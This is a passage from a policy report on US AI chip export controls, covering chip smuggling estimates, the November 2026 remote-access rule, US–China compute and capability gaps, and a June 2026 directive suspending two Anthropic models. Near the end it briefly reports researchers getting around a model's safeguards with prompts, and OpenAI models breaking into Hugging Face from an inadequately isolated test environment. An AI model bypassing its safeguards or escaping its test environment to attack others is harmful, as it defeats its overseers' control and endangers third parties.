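| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | about 18,000 | indictments, one plea deal and press reports |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

(The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.) Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some diverted chips never reached China. It then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

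A rough version of the calculation shows which assumption matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others. That makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are typically about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves about 153,000. Its middle guess is that investigators and journalists have detected 25 per cent of all diversion:

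153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. A rate of 80 per cent lowers this half of the estimate to about 190,000, and a rate of 10 per cent raises it to about 1.5 million. The full model, which repeatedly draws all the uncertain values at random, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can therefore produce nearly the whole range, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It reasons that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

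Epoch AI also made an estimate from the sales end, multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Dealers are fairly easy to find, since selling these chips is not illegal in China. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Sales per dealer are much harder to determine, so Epoch AI assumed a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when the H20 was banned. It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The resulting estimate had a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

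The final estimate is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the supply side. Averaging narrows the range and raises the lower limit to 290,000, above that of either estimate alone. This narrower range assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Both rely on some of the same press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

Earlier estimates were lower but well within Epoch AI's range. Grunewald and Tim Fist, working with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method for counting dealers' sales.

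### What the documented cases show

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the compute on Epoch AI's list, so the documented total depends heavily on how one interprets them.

US prosecutors accuse several people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. The indictment says that most of the servers went to China, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth there, all within April and May 2025. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. This makes it more likely that most of the servers did go to China.

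A strict count would include only the $510 million and exclude Megaspeed, reducing the total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 57,000. Some of those 57,000 rest on charges that no court has tested. The documented cases therefore establish that tens of thousands of restricted chips reached China and make hundreds of thousands plausible. Epoch AI says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, a slightly stronger claim than its own interval supports.

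*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) lists four federal cases since November 2025, in which prosecutors have charged eleven people over roughly $974 million of chips and servers. Typically, a shell company buys the hardware, false papers hide the real customer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the goods on. Besides the Supermicro case, the cases involve Earthmade Computer in California ($300 million), Hao Global in Texas ($160 million) and Janford Realtor in Florida, which did no real estate business despite its name and exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

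The dollar totals measure different things. The Hao Global figure includes chips that agents stopped; according to the plea deal, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. The Earthmade case is not on Epoch AI's list because prosecutors filed it in October 2026. If those shipments occurred before the end of 2025, they are an example of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI had to guess at.

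### Trade records and public tenders

Customs data can point to smuggling even when investigators catch no one. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

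Two countries' figures for the same goods rarely match. Import figures usually include freight and insurance and export figures don't, but that explains a difference of a few per cent, not a sixfold gap. Routing can explain more, because a server assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong may count as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The category also includes ordinary servers with no AI chips in them.

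Still, smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Someone who ships restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to declare them as something else, while the importer in China has much less reason to lie, because having them breaks no Chinese law. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone, or over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. These may include the chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so the figure supports Epoch AI's estimate but can't be added to it.

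*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. Kondi warns that these figures almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips that the documents mention by name.

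The report shows that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and that they bought the chips through publicly recorded contracts. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model, but a laboratory can do a good deal of weapons research with them, and BIS gave Chinese military use as a main reason for the controls.

It is harder to say how many smuggled chips reach China's leading AI developers. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot AI, developer of the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. Researchers have also found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, in six Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But developers could have used those chips legally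 in data centres abroad, so the traces don't show that anyone smuggled them.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, buys Nvidia servers and rents them out. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and its customers included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The arrangement was generally legal as long as the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Megaspeed was not itself Chinese.

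American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025. It located about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000 or so. According to a Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

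Megaspeed's ownership is also in question. Kondi describes a web of owners who may have ties to China, and Alibaba reportedly gave Megaspeed a loan secured by Megaspeed's Malaysian business. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, even the chips it kept in Malaysia would have required licences.

The Information, citing two people, has reported a larger alleged scheme, in which a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips into China through Chinese companies. Nobody has said how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases. If the report is right, that network alone moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, and a detection rate of 25 per cent would seem plausible.

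The Justice Department has taken over the investigation from Commerce. Megaspeed's listing on the Entity List was an administrative decision and doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can train a model on rented chips. In January 2009, BIS advised companies that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The advice remained in place through four years of chip controls, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to own H100s in Malaysia could rent thousands of them there without one.

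The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models in data centres there and bring the models back to China. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report.

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures suggest that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of legally imported and home-made chips, and another 660,000 that had been smuggled in. For smuggled and rented chips together to nearly match the 1.2 million, Chinese companies would have to be renting about half a million H100-equivalents. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the two estimates are almost a year apart and Chinese companies' use of compute has surely grown in between.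 But it suggests that renting was a significant loophole by the time BIS acted.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Its limits on renting apply to data centres anywhere in the world, though some press coverage conflated the rule's two main parts and gave the impression that the limits apply only in five countries.

The first part is an end-use control. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which makes the threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s:

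12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre would reach the limit with about 215 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each of which has 23.6 times the total processing performance of an H20. The limit is low by the standards of frontier training. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about ninety days on 32,500 H100s and would take more than ten years on 760 H100s.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected buildings. The rule adds together the compute in "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies. That would help little with training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work quite well for running a finished model, since different sites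 can serve different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training models more than running them.

If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips are sold and goes over the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that already provided compute above the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule came out have ninety days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about the legal status of some earlier deployments are contestable, and that operators may well challenge them.

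Two provisions soften the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case rather than with a presumption of denial, so the administration can be as strict or as lenient as it likes. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. Many of China's largest buyers of compute run such systems. They could use the same chips to train a language model at night, and BIS would depend largely on the data centre's operator to notice.

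The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and the department says it may also use import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

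Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. The public record supports some of the choices, since the Malaysian trade gap and the Supermicro, Megaspeed and Aperia cases all point to Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore. Much less public evidence exists for Indonesia or Brazil. India is not on the list, although Kondi traced some of the diverted shipments through it.

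### Who enforces the controls

BIS has to enforce the November rule but did not write it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule requires BIS to find out who rents computing power from data centres all over the world, when it has struggled to keep track of the chips themselves. Dennis describes the agency's budget as a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling.

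The Megaspeed case shows how much the government relies on the seller to track down chips. Nvidia searched for them, reported tens of thousands missing and later announced that it had found substantially all of them. The company has the serial numbers and the access to customers that BIS lacks, but it also earned most of the $4.6 billion. Banking and aviation regulators can send their own inspectors to check such a count, but BIS can't do that in Malaysia on its own authority.

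Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. It says it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), which also reports that the scandal has unsettled lenders to the country's data centres. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure, which brings the total to about US$25 million. That is far less than the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, which averaged $1.6 billion a year.

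Each violation carries a criminal penalty of up to twenty years in prison, but prosecutors usually act after the chips have gone. In the Florida case, agents stopped 50 H200s after 400 A100s had left. In the Supermicro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Epoch AI suspects that other, undisclosed government investigations are under way.

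The new rule on renting may be easier to enforce than the rules against smuggling. A shell company can buy one consignment and disappear, so the threat of being refused chips next year doesn't deter it. A data centre with several thousand chips can't move, uses enough electricity to attract attention and needs new chips every few years to keep its customers, so its owner has far more to lose from "future export restrictions". The likely exceptions are operators that don't plan to expand and those that conceal who their customers are.

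### How much leakage a restraint can bear

If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, the harm from leakage is proportional to its scale. Grunewald estimates that closing the smuggling and rental routes completely would leave Chinese developers with little more than half of their present compute, and would almost double the American advantage if they could not replace the loss. The controls have some effect even now, because smuggled chips are expensive. In two cases listed by Epoch AI, buyers in China paid about 28 per cent and about 106 per cent more than the manufacturer's price, which they would not have done if the chips were freely available. For this aim, a policy can be worth having even if it leaks badly, just as a tariff raises prices despite some smuggling.

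Keeping AI chips away from the Chinese military is much harder, and the controls almost certainly fail to do so. Military research can be done with only dozens of chips, and universities with defence ties have been buying them through public contracts.

A restraint regime would have to prevent, or at least detect, large training runs that broke its rules. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for about twenty clusters of the size needed for a run of 10^26 operations in ninety days. The actual number of such clusters is probably much lower, because smuggled chips are spread among many owners and dealers told reporters of orders for a few hundred at a time. But China's legal and domestically made chips would be enough for more than thirty, so China could carry out runs of this size even without smuggling. The controls can still limit how many such runs Chinese developers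 carry out and how much larger the biggest ones get.

Uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips may be a bigger problem for inspectors than the number itself. The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the significant quantity for compute were 32,500 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips would be forty significant quantities wide. An inspector starting now could not tell whether China had ten hidden clusters or none. The random checks in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would not resolve this uncertainty, because they detect registered chips that have gone missing, and a smuggled chip might never have been registered.

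The interaction between renting and smuggling matters to anyone who hopes to turn the controls into a restraint regime. The $1 billion of chips smuggled after the H20 ban suggests that at least some buyers change routes when one closes. If the November rule works, some Chinese companies that now rent chips in Malaysia will give up, some will turn to Chinese chips and some will probably buy from smugglers. A government interested only in its lead would gain from all three, since smuggled chips cost more and are harder to get. But a future inspectorate would lose track of compute it could have observed through the data centre's records.

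Past leakage matters less over time because chips wear out. If governments stopped most smuggling now, the unregistered stock would shrink over several years to a level inspectors could tolerate, although better algorithms would let its owners do more with each chip. Continued smuggling would keep renewing the stock. At Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, it would add enough chips for a cluster capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run every three and a half weeks.

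## Whom the controls restrain: Chinese and American developers compared

Chinese developers have obtained a lot of compute through smugglers and foreign data centres, but American developers still have several times as much. American models are nevertheless only some months ahead. The chip controls seem to limit how widely Chinese developers can run AI more than how capable a model they can build, and they do not limit American developers. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off users' access to an American company's best models, but the order applied to the models rather than to chips.

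### How much compute each side has

Nobody publishes a total for China, so analysts have to construct one. Aqib Zakaria did it from the supply side in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adding up every route by which Chinese companies get chips. He counted about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips, and estimated another 452,000 smuggled and just over a million rented abroad. That makes 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (A companion article gives his total as 2.7 million.)

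His colleague Nick Corvino wrote the companion article for ChinaTalk, working from demand and without seeing Zakaria's figure. He estimated that running AI models for everyone who uses them in China, from chatbot users to the operators of surveillance cameras, would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year, which he converted into 128,000 chips by assuming that training clusters run for about four months a year. The two add up to roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, being installed or in reserve:

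558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match with Zakaria's count is weak evidence for Corvino's estimate. Corvino notes that using 10 per cent instead of 20 would give 5.6 million, and using 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. He also appears to count idle time twice. His 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests or training runs, and the 20 per cent adjusts for idle chips again. On his own assumptions, only about 280,000 chips are working at a given moment, and dividing that by 0.20 gives 1.4 million. Zakaria's count is also uncertain, but it is the better guide.

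Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a figure that includes the chips China makes itself. The ratio by location is therefore about seven to one. Counting by user would give a somewhat different ratio, because Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and American companies own chips there.

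The gap between developers matters more for frontier models than the gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. Together, the five laboratories had 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to all companies, universities and government offices in China combined.

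The Institute for Progress projects that the five largest American developers will have roughly ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese developers at the end of 2026. Applied to the American developers' compute at the end of 2025, that ratio would give the Chinese developers about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of China's total. That share is plausible because, by Epoch AI's estimate, most AI compute anywhere probably goes not to frontier developers but to uses such as ranking videos and targeting advertisements. But Parrack's estimate for a single leading laboratory on each side was only about 3.5 to one, so ten to one is probably near the upper end of what the evidence supports.

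### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, though Chinese companies have closed models too.

The smallest recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. When Moonshot launched the model in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index. Willison, a software developer who tracks new models, noted that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58).

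Other measures give a longer lag. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months when models are compared by the length of task they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to public questions, which can also get into its training data by accident.

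Rankings based on users' votes make the gap look smaller still. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web (2026). These figures aren't comparable, because the earlier one is a difference in benchmark scores, while the later one divides a 39-point difference by a rating of about 1,500 on a scale with an arbitrary starting point. If the ratings work as they do in chess, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Chinese developers have clearly narrowed the gap since 2023, but by less than these figures suggest.

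American models are further ahead in cybersecurity, the capability that worries governments most. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. They also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

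| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on the network, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the browser test, which also gives credit for partial progress. The best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, had scored 24 per cent. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would have got much less help from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. One complete attack in ten is far fewer than seven, but anyone who downloads K3's weights has a model that can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty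 for setting off alarms, which inflates all the models' results.

In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the lag at six to seven months. Estimates based on recent models thus range from three to about seven months, and the lag may be a few months longer on private tests.

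### How a tenfold gap in chips becomes a lag of months

A lag of months is roughly what one should expect from a tenfold gap, because the frontier moves so fast. Let effective compute mean the amount of raw compute a developer uses, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows at the same rate on both sides, the developer with fewer chips reaches each level of capability after a delay that depends only on the size of the gap and the rate of growth:

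lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

If the compute in large models quadruples each year, the faster of the rates cited earlier, and Amodei is right that better methods cut the cost of a given model by a factor of 4 a year, then effective compute grows by a factor of 16 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap gives a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 16, or 0.83 years (10 months). With the slowest growth rates cited earlier, the lag would be about 14 months, and with the fastest, about five.

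At the middle rate, a lag of three months corresponds to a twofold gap in compute and a lag of seven months to a fivefold gap. If the gap is about ten to one, Chinese developers are perhaps three to seven months ahead of where their chips alone would put them. If Parrack's 3.5 to one is closer to the truth, the formula predicts a lag of five months, and Chinese developers are doing about as well as their chips would allow.

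Part of any remaining difference comes from how developers divide their chips between training models and serving them to users. A model is trained once, but serving it takes more computation with every request. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model, or about 1,300 H800s running for ninety days. Even if the company understated that figure by a third, as Corvino suspects, the training used a tiny part of China's stock of chips. OpenAI, with around a billion users, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve them. A Chinese laboratory with fewer customers can use a larger share of its chips to train its next model.

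The shortage also hurts most in serving models to customers. A company that can't run enough copies of its model has to turn customers away, slow the service down or charge more. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Weaker demand from Chinese businesses explains some of that gap. Corvino puts their use of AI models through developers' interfaces at about 40 per cent of the American level. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted the general pattern, with China matching American models while the United States kept a large lead in total compute and benefited from it as companies used AI across the economy.

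Chinese developers also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The rival has already paid for the experiments that taught its model to answer well, and the imitator needs few chips to copy the result. Distillation works less well where the rival's model refuses to answer, and American developers train their models to refuse most requests to write attack code. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why K3 is so much weaker in cybersecurity than in general tests. K3's results are consistent with that explanation, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what the company trained it on.

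Published research helps in the same way. Moonshot itself has published a new way of passing information between a model's layers that matched the standard design with 20 per cent less training compute, and other laboratories are free to use it. Finding such improvements takes many experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI used more of its research compute on experiments than on final training runs. A laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments and has to take more of its ideas from others. The shortage therefore probably reduces Chinese developers' originality more than the quality of their models, and it would hurt them more if American developers published less and made distillation harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expects Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

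If an American model can do serious damage, a Chinese equivalent is likely to follow within months. The chip shortage would still limit how many copies a Chinese company could run itself. But if the company releases the weights, anyone abroad can run the model on chips they can legally obtain.

### What a world without the controls would look like

Judging what the controls have achieved would require comparing China's present models with those its developers would have built with free access to Nvidia's chips, and the size of the lag does not measure that difference.

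How much the controls restrain Chinese developers depends first on how many more chips those developers would otherwise have bought. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, its own chipmakers could not match that amount of computing power before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029. Those chips would also roughly double China's stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk. But it is unclear whether Chinese companies could have paid for them. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers are constrained by capital as well as compute. He thinks these constraints, along with Beijing's priorities, have turned the industry towards efficient models, wide adoption and robotics instead of the largest possible systems. Some of this shift would presumably have happened without the controls.

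The formula above implies that doubling the compute of China's leading laboratories would shorten their lag by about three months. That would eliminate all of the lag Raschka measured but less than half of the one Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. The formula is crude, and it would overstate the benefit if the developers used most of the additional chips to serve customers.

A useful comparison group would be developers with similar money and talent but no restrictions on chips. Amazon owns one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world, yet Raschka's figures put its open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, at 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have been aiming for a cheap model instead of the strongest one, but its lag shows that a company can be six months behind for reasons unrelated to export controls.

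Another test is whether progress at Chinese laboratories falters some time after the rules tighten, as they did for the H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, while developers elsewhere carry on as before. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed between 2023 and early 2026, which is evidence against a large effect on model quality, but it might have narrowed faster without the controls. Any effect would also be delayed and hard to detect, because chips last for years and many have leaked past the controls. The evidence so far is strong that the controls have kept Chinese developers short of compute, but much weaker that they have held back the best Chinese models by more than a few months.

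### No ceiling on American training

American companies do not need a licence to buy chips at home, so the controls do not require them to test the models they train, report large training runs or let anyone inspect their data centres.

American developers' compute has grown accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. If all those chips could work on one job, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than two days. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

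Chipmakers are expanding to match. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, or about 70 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. The capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year.

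The controls may even help American developers grow. While memory and packaging are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell to American buyers the chips it may not sell to Chinese ones. In the short run, the controls therefore do little to reduce the world's stock of AI compute. They move chips from Chinese buyers to buyers they don't restrict. In the long run, losing the Chinese market might lead Nvidia and its suppliers to build less capacity, but that effect is probably small with demand as high as it has been in 2026.

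Money, electricity and the supply of chips limit American developers, but none of these limits depends on how safely the developers work.

### The directive of June 2026

For nearly three weeks in 2026, the US government used export law against an American developer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defended computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agreed (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

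Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. A report of the findings reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

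Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and an older Kimi model. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures for doing so. More than a hundred cybersecurity experts asked the administration to withdraw the order. They wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that taking it from defenders was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind.

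Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the 2018 act to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had long sent private letters of this kind to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner.

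The government also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the agency lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. When BIS restricted rented compute in November, it took a safer legal route by attaching the licence requirement to the chips that go into a data centre.

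Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, letting a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Four days later he lifted the rest of the order, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. By then the company had trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and some of its compute for testing and research. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

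### Whether the directive restrained a developer

On paper, the order controlled only who could use the models and did not mention how Anthropic trained them. American citizens could have kept using Fable throughout June if the company had been able to identify them. A developer that checks its customers' citizenship in advance could comply with the next such order and keep its domestic business running. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports the government's stated concern that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. BIS justifies its chip restrictions with the same concern about rivals.

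In practice the order went much further, taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people three days after its release. The company got the product back after strengthening the safeguards, but under the chip controls a Chinese laboratory can't regain access to chips that way. The order is the best example so far for anyone who hopes that export law can enforce safety rules.

The ban on foreign employees could have mattered even more. American laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, and for two weeks those at Anthropic could not legally work with the company's best models. Such a licence requirement would slow a laboratory's research as well as its sales if the government kept it in place. This was the only part of the episode in which export law restricted AI development within the United States. The restriction depended on nationality, however, so a laboratory staffed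 entirely by Americans could carry on at full speed.

The directive has serious faults as a model for a restraint regime. The government acted by private letter against one company and published no standard that others could follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. It also notes that the order departed sharply from the administration's hands-off policy, under which Commerce had abandoned the Diffusion Rule for burdening American companies. If other models could do the same thing, as Anthropic's tests suggest, suspending two models did little to make anyone safer.

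An order about access also would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face the following month. OpenAI was testing its own models with the safeguards turned down, not exporting anything. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the break-in to inadequate isolation of the test environment. A rule to prevent such failures would have to govern what developers do inside their own laboratories, which neither the chip controls nor the June letter covered.

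### What states that depend on US models learned

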